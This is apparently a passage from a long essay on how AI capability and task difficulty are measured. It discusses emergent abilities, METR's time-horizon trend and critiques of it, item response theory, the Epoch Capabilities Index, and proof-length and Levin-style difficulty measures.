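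Skill at games can also be measured by strength, which has no upper limit, or by win rate, which can't exceed 100%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 in three games out of four. Chess programs on cheap phones already beat world champions, so making a program stronger hardly raises its win rate against people. The Elo rating is the logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength, so exponential growth in strength appears as a straight line in Elo.

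The choice of measure can therefore determine the answer to a policy question. Fogelson and colleagues argue that restricting a rival's access to computer chips can preserve a lead in abilities whose value is unbounded, but only delays the rival where the value is bounded.

### Apparent jumps in ability

An earlier debate was about "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

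Suppose models have to write a five-digit number, and their accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as they get larger. If errors are independent, their chance of getting the whole number right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found this pattern in the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on long answers rose sharply with model size, but scores for the same answers improved smoothly when based on the number of wrong symbols. Testing on more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model puts the highest probability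 on the correct choice.

Later work limited this argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training on two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to improve only once the models' training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a threshold. This threshold remained under two continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objected that jumps also remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. It also criticized the test for emergence, because four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold used for BIG-Bench despite the obvious jump.

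Changing the metric can also weaken a trend, not just rescale it. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the probability a model gave the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other listed choices, the share of questions above that threshold fell to about 40%.

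A model's multiple-choice score depends on the probability it gives to each wrong choice as well as to the correct one. Two models can give the correct answer the same probability and still get different scores, so neither metric can be calculated from the other. Scoring the listed choices with a continuous metric did not restore the lost predictability.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during training. They don't yet know which jumps in behavior come from real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

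### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

Some conclusions hold on every difficulty scale that ranks the problems in the same order.

| Conclusion | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Model A handles larger pigeonhole formulas than model B | Yes |
| Models first solved the seven-hole formula in month 60 | Yes |
| There was no progress for a year | Yes |
| Model B reached model A's level 18 months later | Yes |
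| Model A has a higher average than model B | No |
| Progress is exponential, accelerating or slowing | No |
| Models improved more this year than last year | No |
| The gap in ability between two developers is closing | No |

Changing the difficulty scale can reverse which model has the higher average, because averages depend on the distances between problems. Suppose that model A reaches three holes in one test and seven in another, while model B reaches five and six. Model B has the higher average when difficulty is measured in divisions (25 to 24), but model A has the higher average when it is measured in conflicts (about 3,550 to 520). The median of an odd number of results avoids this problem because it is always one of the results.

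A time delay is a better way to express the gap between two developers. In the example based on METR's trend, the fixed-budget developer is about 1.6 years behind in late 2026 and 4.4 years behind in 2033. These delays are the same whether we compare success rates or time horizons, even though the gap in success rate closes while the gap in time horizon widens.

The claims that fail need an interval scale, on which a difference of one unit always means the same amount, as with degrees Celsius. *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such scale exists for AI ability. METR's time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If each minute represented the same amount of ability, this update would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is an increase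 of 1.3 doublings.

Lewis also compared the time horizon with the percentage of METR's tasks that each model completed. Every six percentage points correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon, so the same results look roughly linear as percentages and exponential as time horizons.

Analysts often take logarithms before they look for acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took the logarithm of the time horizon, so "acceleration" there means growth faster than exponential. On the original scale, even a constant doubling time would count as acceleration. The study found acceleration in three of its four metrics, but not in the fourth, which was based on a set of machine learning problems.

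A smooth change of scale can remove a gradual change in a trend's speed, but not a sudden one. If the slope suddenly triples on one scale, it also triples on the new scale, because the conversion multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number. Epoch AI found that scores had risen two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among other models. If there was a sharp break, a smooth change of scale can't have produced it. But several gradual curves also fit the data well, and a gradual curve might be a straight line on another scale.

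The scale might also have a break. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and Lewis points out that the apparent acceleration began around the time models had mastered most of the short ones. If the longer tasks distinguish more sharply between models, steady progress would seem to speed up at that point.

### Forecasts about particular tasks

Forecasters might object that they don't need a scale of ability. They want to know when an AI system will first be able to do a particular job, and that date is the same on every scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking important milestones directly instead of combining them into one number, and comparing models by putting their outputs side by side.

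This works well for reporting what has already happened. But a forecast has to extend a trend beyond the data, and a trend can be extended in a straight line on only some scales. In the invented history, suppose that someone in month 60 wants to know when models will solve the formulas with eight and ten holes. The answer depends on what they assume will stay constant:

| Assumption | Months until eight holes | Months until ten holes |
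|---|---|---|
| Divisions double every 21 months | 9 | 23 |
| Models gain one hole every 15 months | 15 | 45 |
| Conflicts double every 6 months, and each extra hole multiplies them by 8 | 18 | 54 |

The first two assumptions use the average pace over the whole history. The third continues the rule that generated the history and takes the factor of 8 from the last step in Verma's data. Verma warns that these few values don't show how conflicts grow for larger formulas. If the factor keeps rising, the wait will be longer than under the third assumption.

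The doubling time of divisions lengthened from 13 months to 37, so a careful forecaster would reject the first assumption. A long record can therefore rule out some scales. The other two assumptions are harder to tell apart with only five data points, and their forecasts differ by three months for eight holes and nine months for ten. The choice of scale generally matters less for tasks just beyond what models can already do.

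The predicted dates change when the forecaster fits a new straight line on a new difficulty scale, but not when they convert the whole fitted curve to that scale.

The forecaster also has to know how hard the task is on the chosen scale. If the length doubles every six months and they underestimate the task's length by a factor of 10, the predicted date will be about 20 months too early. For an unsolved mathematical problem, forecasters usually don't know the length of the shortest proof or of the proof that someone will eventually find.

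## Human working time as a difficulty scale

Human working time seems to avoid much of this trouble. A researcher can time people on a task without deciding what counts as a step or finding the shortest solution. Somebody has to finish the task, so the method gives no number for an unsolved mathematical problem. But for work that people already do, it puts very different tasks on one scale. METR's chart of time horizons is the best-known example.

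### From timed experts to a time horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score the result of each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They usually get the same instructions and resources as the AI systems.

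METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours, the product is 8 and its cube root is 2, so this is a two-hour task. A fourth engineer who gives up after six hours doesn't change the result. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that using the ordinary average instead would make the times about 25% longer.

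An AI system then attempts each task, in recent evaluations six times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the human time in minutes, *t*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

A higher *α* means a more capable system, and a higher *β* means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

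*t* = 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup>.

For example, if *α* is 6 and *β* is 0.75, the horizon is 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The same curve gives a success rate of 95% on 16-minute tasks, 82% on 64-minute tasks and 18% on tasks of about 17 hours. The rate falls to 80% at 71 minutes, which is the system's 80% time horizon.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work on its own. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can complete several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

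METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. A thousand separate one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem. Human time therefore partly resembles proof depth, although it still includes all the time one person spends, even on parts that a team could have split up.

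### The trend as of November 2026

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

The models soon outgrew this set too. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. That month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and says she doesn't take the specific number literally. In May, METR began warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

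METR's updated measurement, released on 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

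Earlier doubling times were longer. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the historical figure at about 210 days, with 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as seen in August 2025 | 6.9 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 6.1 months | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 4.4 months | 6.5-fold |
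| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The update's title also says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is the cost of timing people. To time two experts on each of 50 forty-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for at least 4,000 hours of skilled work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the human completion times for the new long tasks are estimates.

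METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment and that no program can score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

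These grades can be ranked, but nobody knows how far apart they are, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. We can therefore learn little about this kind of work from the figures of a work week and 3.6 months.

### Which expert, with which tools?

Measuring difficulty by human working time doesn't require choosing a list of inference rules, because experts use whatever steps they know. Working time also includes the search for a solution, which the length of the shortest proof leaves out. In both respects, it is closer to what people usually mean by difficulty.

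The time a task takes depends on who does it. Someone who recognizes the counting argument behind a pigeonhole formula might need a few minutes to show that it has no solution, while someone who doesn't might spend days splitting it into cases. Similarly, someone who knows the Lean tactic `omega` can replace 45 lines of a proof with one. A difficulty scale based on working time therefore depends on the choice of expert, just as one based on proof length depends on the choice of proof system.

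METR makes this choice when it hires contractors who know their field but have never seen the project. It therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who already knows the code might be much faster. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would also beat the contractors' times.

Tools matter just as much, and they now include the AI systems themselves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight.

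So the same improvement to the same script was an eight-hour task with one assistant and a 4.4-hour task with the other. This was only one task in a small trial of the method, so the factor of 1.8 may be quite different elsewhere. The direction of the change is hardly surprising, since a 300-step proof also gets shorter when someone adds a lemma to the library.

As with the proof, the measured trend then depends on whether METR updates its difficulty labels. If METR kept the old times, it would be comparing new AI systems with experts who use older tools. If it timed the experts again, every existing system's horizon would fall.

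If better tools made experts 1.8 times as fast over a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months measured with their original task times would become about 4.8 months with the new ones. The original times are better for comparing AI systems with one another, while the new times are better for estimating how much of today's staff time an AI system would save.

This calculation assumes that the tools speed up every task equally. If they speed up writing code more than finding bugs, the order of the tasks can change too, and no single factor will convert the old times into the new ones.

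### Converting human time into AI difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

In an earlier METR note from March 2026, Alexander Barry examined how the horizons depend on modeling choices. Barry found that predictions improved when all AI systems shared the same *β* instead of each having its own. Replacing the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve didn't help. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because Barry fitted a separate curve to each system, which left little data for each one.

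They therefore fitted a single curve for all the systems:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* *f*(log<sub>2</sub> *t*)

The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can be nonlinear, but it never decreases as human time increases. If *f* is linear, the formula is equivalent to METR's with a shared *β*.

In a second version, Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and solver ability together from which solvers succeeded at which tasks. A task's difficulty may be above or below what *f* predicts from its human time, and related tasks may deviate together. This version also allows for repeated attempts tending to have the same outcome. In the data, all attempts by one system at one task agreed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if each attempt were an independent draw at the success rate METR's type of curve predicts.

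The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose *f* were completely flat there. A system would then have the same success rate on 2-minute tasks as on 30-minute tasks. If that rate rose from 49% to 51%, the horizon would jump from less than 2 minutes to more than 30. A gain of two percentage points would therefore count as almost four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

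Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting the results on each group from the other four. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly ones from the time of GPT-4. For most individual systems the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest systems the old and new curves nearly coincide.

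The flat region therefore mostly changes how to read the early part of METR's chart. It's a bigger problem for anyone extending the chart, because the data for this curve stop at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If there were another flat region between one week and one month, AI systems could cross it very quickly. A steep region would slow them down, and neither would show up in METR's straight-line fit.

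Nguyen and Fithian's second version gives each AI system an ability score that doesn't refer to minutes. Once stretched and shifted, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, since neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to calculate a horizon.

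### Horizons for other kinds of work

Within a single set of tasks, a flat region makes human time a poor guide to AI difficulty over one range. The relationship between human time and AI difficulty varies much more between kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that those for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models are bad at seeing what is on the screen.

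A model with a two-hour horizon on software would then have a horizon of 1.2 to 3 minutes on visual tasks. A ten-minute visual task would be harder for it than a one-hour programming task, while the programming task is harder for people. The pigeonhole and Tseitin formulas' order of difficulty also reversed when the proof system changed.

In some collections of tasks, human time hardly predicts whether a model succeeds. Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. Among these jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, although the price should reflect the hours of work fairly well. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite similarly weak relationships for video understanding and for a broad range of labor-market tasks.

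Even within software and research, METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in that they have clear goals, need little background knowledge, and can be scored by a program. AI companies can train models on tasks with these properties, so Kwa thinks it is hard to build an automatically scored benchmark that doesn't overstate how well models do in practice. METR's developers also tend to write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two, which could bias the selection.

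The gap may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published about AI use on their own research. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on another index instead of using direct METR measurements, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

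A constant gap would shift the dates in a forecast without changing the doubling time. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. If that continues, the doubling time for everyday research differs from the one for benchmark tasks, but five months of data from one company is too little to tell.

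Kwa also warns against reading too much into very long or very reliable horizons:

- Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, so a 50% horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that people can hand over all ten-hour tasks.
- To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones among them.
- A horizon of several months isn't well defined. People usually do projects of that length together, with feedback from a manager, and METR's tasks involve no collaboration.

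### How timing errors affect the trend

The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid timings, sometimes because too few people had succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. The confidence intervals for individual models are also wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

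He defends the trend anyway, because the tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, a factor of about 10,000. Only errors that change with task length affect the doubling time, and over such a wide range even those have a limited effect.

Suppose the shortest times are correct, the longest are twice as long as they should be, and the error grows steadily in between. The true range is then a factor of 5,000 instead of 10,000, or 12.3 doublings instead of 13.3. A horizon that seemed to double every 7 months over the whole range would actually have doubled every 7.6 months.

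ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found much the same in METR's data. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

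The public data are not enough to test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers. If it did, the long tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR's times suggest, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

This defense works much less well for the recent acceleration than for the long-run trend. Suppose the horizon has gone from 5 hours to 40 in 10.8 months, which is three doublings at 3.6 months each. If the 40-hour tasks actually take people only 20 hours, there were two doublings at 5.4 months each. The twofold error therefore changes the estimated doubling time by 1.8 months, compared with 0.6 months for the long-run trend, even though the recent doubling time is much shorter.

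METR is least likely to have timed the longest tasks. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of these tasks could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. Such an error could also affect the figure of 3.6 months, because the November 2026 update includes even longer tasks. AI systems have clearly improved a great deal on these tasks, but any measure of how much faster they are improving than in 2024 depends heavily on the estimated times.

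### Predicting human time from model results

BRIDGE, a method from February 2026, reverses the usual procedure and predicts how long people need for a task from how well models do on it. This could save a lot of money, because running models costs far less than paying experts for weeks of work. It could also extend the time scale to benchmarks that nobody has timed.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human working time, so tasks at either end of that range are about equally hard for AI. A method that estimates human working time from model results alone therefore can't distinguish them. A guess in the middle, at about eight minutes, could be almost four times too high or too low.

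Predicting human time from model results also assumes that the same tasks are hard for models and people. For example, models might fail a visual task that takes people two minutes as often as they fail a programming task that takes people two hours. A method calibrated on programming tasks would then estimate that the visual task takes people two hours. A time horizon calculated from that estimate would look like a comparison with people but would mostly restate the models' own scores. The only way to catch such an error is to time people on at least a sample of the new tasks.

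## Difficulty measures that depend less on the proof system

Human working time depends on the expert and the tools, much as proof length depends on the rules of inference. Logicians and AI evaluators have other measures that may depend less on such choices. A measure would be ideal for forecasting if it passed five tests:

1. Renaming the symbols in a task doesn't change its difficulty.
2. Tasks have the same order of difficulty for different reasoners, whether people, solvers or AI models.
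3. A known rule converts the measure into others, such as steps, hours or success rates.
4. A new lemma or tool doesn't make the difficulty collapse.
5. The measure has room above current models, so it can show further progress.

### Length within the Frege class

By Reckhow's theorem, switching from one textbook's Frege axioms and rules to another's changes the length of a theorem's shortest proof by at most a polynomial factor. Renaming the variables doesn't change this length, and it has no upper limit across theorems.

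Adding a single lemma with a 200-line proof to the axioms reduces this length by at most 200 lines, because those lines can be put at the start of any proof that uses the lemma. The saving can be larger if the lemma is a template that a proof uses in many versions, because a Frege system has to prove each version separately. A stronger system, such as one that allows new names for formulas, might shorten some proofs exponentially.

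Comparing proof lengths "up to a polynomial factor" makes sense only for an infinite family of theorems. It can distinguish a family whose proofs grow polynomially from one whose proofs grow exponentially. It doesn't help compare two particular benchmark problems, even if their proof lengths are 30 and 30,000, because 30,000 is only slightly more than 30 cubed.

Frege length is also hard to calculate. Alekhnovich, Buss, Moran and Pitassi proved that estimating it to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Even an estimate to within a polynomial factor would break Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Suppose an eavesdropper wants one bit of a secret key and writes one formula for the claim that the bit is 0 and another for the claim that it is 1. Both have variables for the secret numbers behind the public messages. Frege systems have a short proof that the two formulas can't both be true. Putting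 the real secret numbers into the true formula turns this proof into a short refutation of the false one. The true formula has no refutation, so the eavesdropper could use estimates of refutation length to find the bit.

The short refutation exists even though the eavesdropper doesn't know those numbers, but the true formula has no refutation of any length. Anyone who could estimate refutation lengths would therefore learn the bit.

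### The shortest proof in a stated list of systems

Another measure is the length of the shortest proof in any of several named proof systems. If those systems are resolution, cutting planes and arithmetic modulo 2, the pigeonhole formula for seven holes takes at most 280 steps and the Tseitin formula on a 40-node expander takes at most 39. Neither formula then looks hard only because someone chose the wrong system for it. Length is better counted in symbols than in steps, because a step in one system may do more than a step in another.

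Such a list is itself a proof system, in which every proof starts with a label for the system it uses. It simulates every system on the list. Adding a system never raises a problem's measured difficulty, but a new tool can still lower it sharply.

The list also does badly on problems that need two ideas at once. One example combines a pigeonhole formula with a Tseitin formula, adding "or *x*" to every clause of the first and "or not *x*" to every clause of the second, where *x* is a new variable. The pigeonhole formula is left if *x* is false and the Tseitin formula is left if *x* is true, so a refutation has to deal with both. Cutting planes suits the pigeonhole half and polynomial calculus modulo 2 suits the Tseitin half, but neither is known to have polynomial-length proofs of both. A person who knew both ideas would use one for each half. The list would reflect this only if it included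 a system that combines the two kinds of inference.

Writing a proof gives an upper bound on this measure. Computing the exact value requires finding the shortest proof in every system on the list, and finding a shortest proof is NP-hard even for resolution.

### An optimal proof system

In 1989 Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák studied whether there is an *optimal* proof system, one that simulates all others. For any family of theorems, proofs in an optimal system would be as short as in any other system, up to a polynomial. If difficulty were measured by proof length in an optimal system, a new rule of inference could reduce it at most polynomially, because the optimal system would also simulate the system with the new rule.

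Nobody seems to have settled whether an optimal proof system exists. Krajíček and Pudlák proved that one does if NE = coNE, a counterpart of NP = coNP in which the evidence may be exponentially long. NP = coNP would imply NE = coNE, so a proof that no optimal system exists would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. This is one reason to expect such a proof to be difficult.

They also restated the question without propositional logic. Gödel showed that a consistent theory of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. But for any given *n*, it can prove that none of its proofs of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction, and Pudlák showed that the length of the proof needed to establish this grows only polynomially with *n*. An optimal proof system exists if and only if some consistent theory with finitely many axioms can prove the same kind of statement about every other such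 theory, including much stronger ones, in proofs whose length grows polynomially with *n*.

A workable substitute is the system in which a proof of a formula is a ZFC proof that the formula is a tautology. ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory, and nearly all of mathematics can be built on it. This system simulates every propositional system that ZFC can prove sound, including all those in the earlier sections. For example, a ZFC proof can simulate a cutting planes proof by verifying, line by line, that the cutting planes checker accepts it, then adding a fixed argument that the checker accepts only proofs of tautologies.

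Proof length in ZFC is therefore about as independent of the proof system as a measure can be in practice. But it still doesn't precisely measure the difficulty of a single problem, and the argument about the eavesdropper applies to it too.

### Levin's measure: program length and running time

Leonid Levin proposed a measure that uses programs instead of proofs. Suppose a computer can check whether a proposed solution to a task is correct. Take all the programs that print a correct solution, and let a program *p* have a length of |*p*| bits and a running time of *t* steps. The difficulty of the task is the smallest value of

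|*p*| + log<sub>2</sub> *t*.

A 100-bit program that runs for 2<sup>40</sup> steps scores 140. A 110-bit program that runs for 2<sup>20</sup> steps scores 130, so ten extra bits are worth adding if they make the program a million times faster.

The logarithm comes from a search method that Levin also invented. The method runs all programs side by side and checks everything they print, giving each program a share of the time that halves with every additional bit of length. After 2<sup>*k*</sup> total steps, a program of length |*p*| has run for about 2<sup>*k*−|*p*|</sup> steps, so the search finds a solution once *k* reaches about |*p*| + log<sub>2</sub> *t*. Levin's measure is thus the logarithm of the time that a search with no prior knowledge would need, excluding the time for checking.

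The short program for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi has about 190 characters, or 1,500 bits. Changing 5 disks to 15 adds one character, or 8 bits. The thousandfold increase in the number of moves adds about 10 bits for running time, so the program's score rises by only about 18 bits.

If a library already contained the function, the program would shrink to its last line, and the score would fall to roughly 200 bits. But if a new tool runs no faster than its written-out code, it can't lower the score by more bits than it takes to write the tool, because a program could include that code. For the same reason, switching to another programming language changes the score by at most the length of a translator plus the logarithm of the slowdown. Renaming the 56 variables of the seven-hole pigeonhole formula can add about 250 bits, enough to describe the new order of the names.

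These limits are still large compared with the differences between many tasks. If a translator takes 10,000 bits, two tasks whose scores differ by 18 bits can easily switch order. Each extra bit doubles the search time, so a library function that saves 1,300 bits cuts it by a factor of 2^1,300.

Anyone who knows a solution can in principle calculate its shortest description by Levin's measure. A program that prints the solution sets an upper limit, so there are only finitely many programs and running times to try, but the number is exponential. Allender, Buhrman and colleagues proved in 2006 that if polynomial-size circuits could calculate Levin's measure, such circuits could also solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time.

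Levin's measure also works best for tasks with a single answer to find. If the task is to find the fastest general method, there may be no answer, because Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some functions, any program that computes the function can be replaced by one that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs.

### Difficulty estimated from results

Evaluators can avoid the search for a shortest proof or program by letting test results determine difficulty. In item response theory, each solver has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*. The two-parameter formula for the chance that the solver succeeds is

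*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>).

A solver whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The slope determines how quickly the chance of success changes around that point. A program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that make the observed results most likely.

Suppose that task A has difficulty 0 and slope 1, while task B has difficulty 1 and slope 2.

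| Solver's ability | Chance on task A | Chance on task B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% |

Task B has the higher difficulty, but it is slightly easier for the strongest solver. The two curves cross at an ability of 2. So this method doesn't always rank tasks in the same order for all solvers. A version in which all tasks share one slope rules out such crossings by assumption.

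Abilities and difficulties have no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to all of them leaves the predictions the same, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. A difficulty of 3 can therefore only be interpreted relative to the solvers and other tasks in the sample.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou fitted this formula to the results of 24 models on ProofGrid's 15 tasks. They used Fisher information, which for one task is *a*<sup>2</sup>*p*(1 − *p*), to measure how well each task separates models. For task B above, it is 1 for a solver with ability 1 but only 0.07 for a solver with ability 3, because a task that a model nearly always solves gives little evidence about how good the model is.

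They distinguish two kinds of benchmark saturation. In *ceiling saturation*, the best two or three models score around 95% or more. In *discriminative saturation*, most models score above 90%. They argue that only the second makes a benchmark obsolete, because a test on which the top models score near the maximum can still separate the others. That is reasonable for comparing a wide range of models, but forecasters usually care about the strongest ones, and ceiling saturation already makes those hard to tell apart.

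ProofGrid also includes challenge tasks that no model in the study solved. These leave room for progress, but the results can't show how much. If every model fails a task, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the data about equally well.

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the tasks used to test them. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, slightly more than the larger o3. But o3 ranked above o4-mini on ProofGrid, where o4-mini was consistently in the bottom half of the 24 models and scored 6% on one proof-writing task, compared with o3's 22%.

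A problem's estimated difficulty can change when only its symbols change. Llama 3.3 dropped from 100% on pigeonhole formulas to 7% on scrambled versions, which would make the scrambled versions look far harder, although their shortest proofs are the same length as the originals'.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI applies almost the same formula to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives a model's predicted score on a benchmark as

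1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is a slope that reflects how widely the difficulty of its questions varies.

The index exists because, as Epoch AI notes, individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The index can put an old and a new benchmark on one scale when some models have been tested on both. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Scores have no upper limit, but the index needs new, harder benchmarks to distinguish future models.

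The overall score hides differences between subjects. To calculate a mathematics score, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics results alone. It calculates software scores the same way. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software, at 167.

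Suppose a software benchmark has a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2. Fable's software score would predict a result of 60% and Astra's would predict 45%, even though Astra has the higher overall score. Adding software benchmarks to the general index would favor Fable, and adding mathematics benchmarks would favor Astra. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength in software across most generations of Claude models.

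These subject scores can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software over the long run, because the method scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show an individual model's strengths.

A model's score can also change when Epoch AI adds new models or benchmarks, even if nobody retests the model. Some developers may optimize for the benchmarks in the index, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

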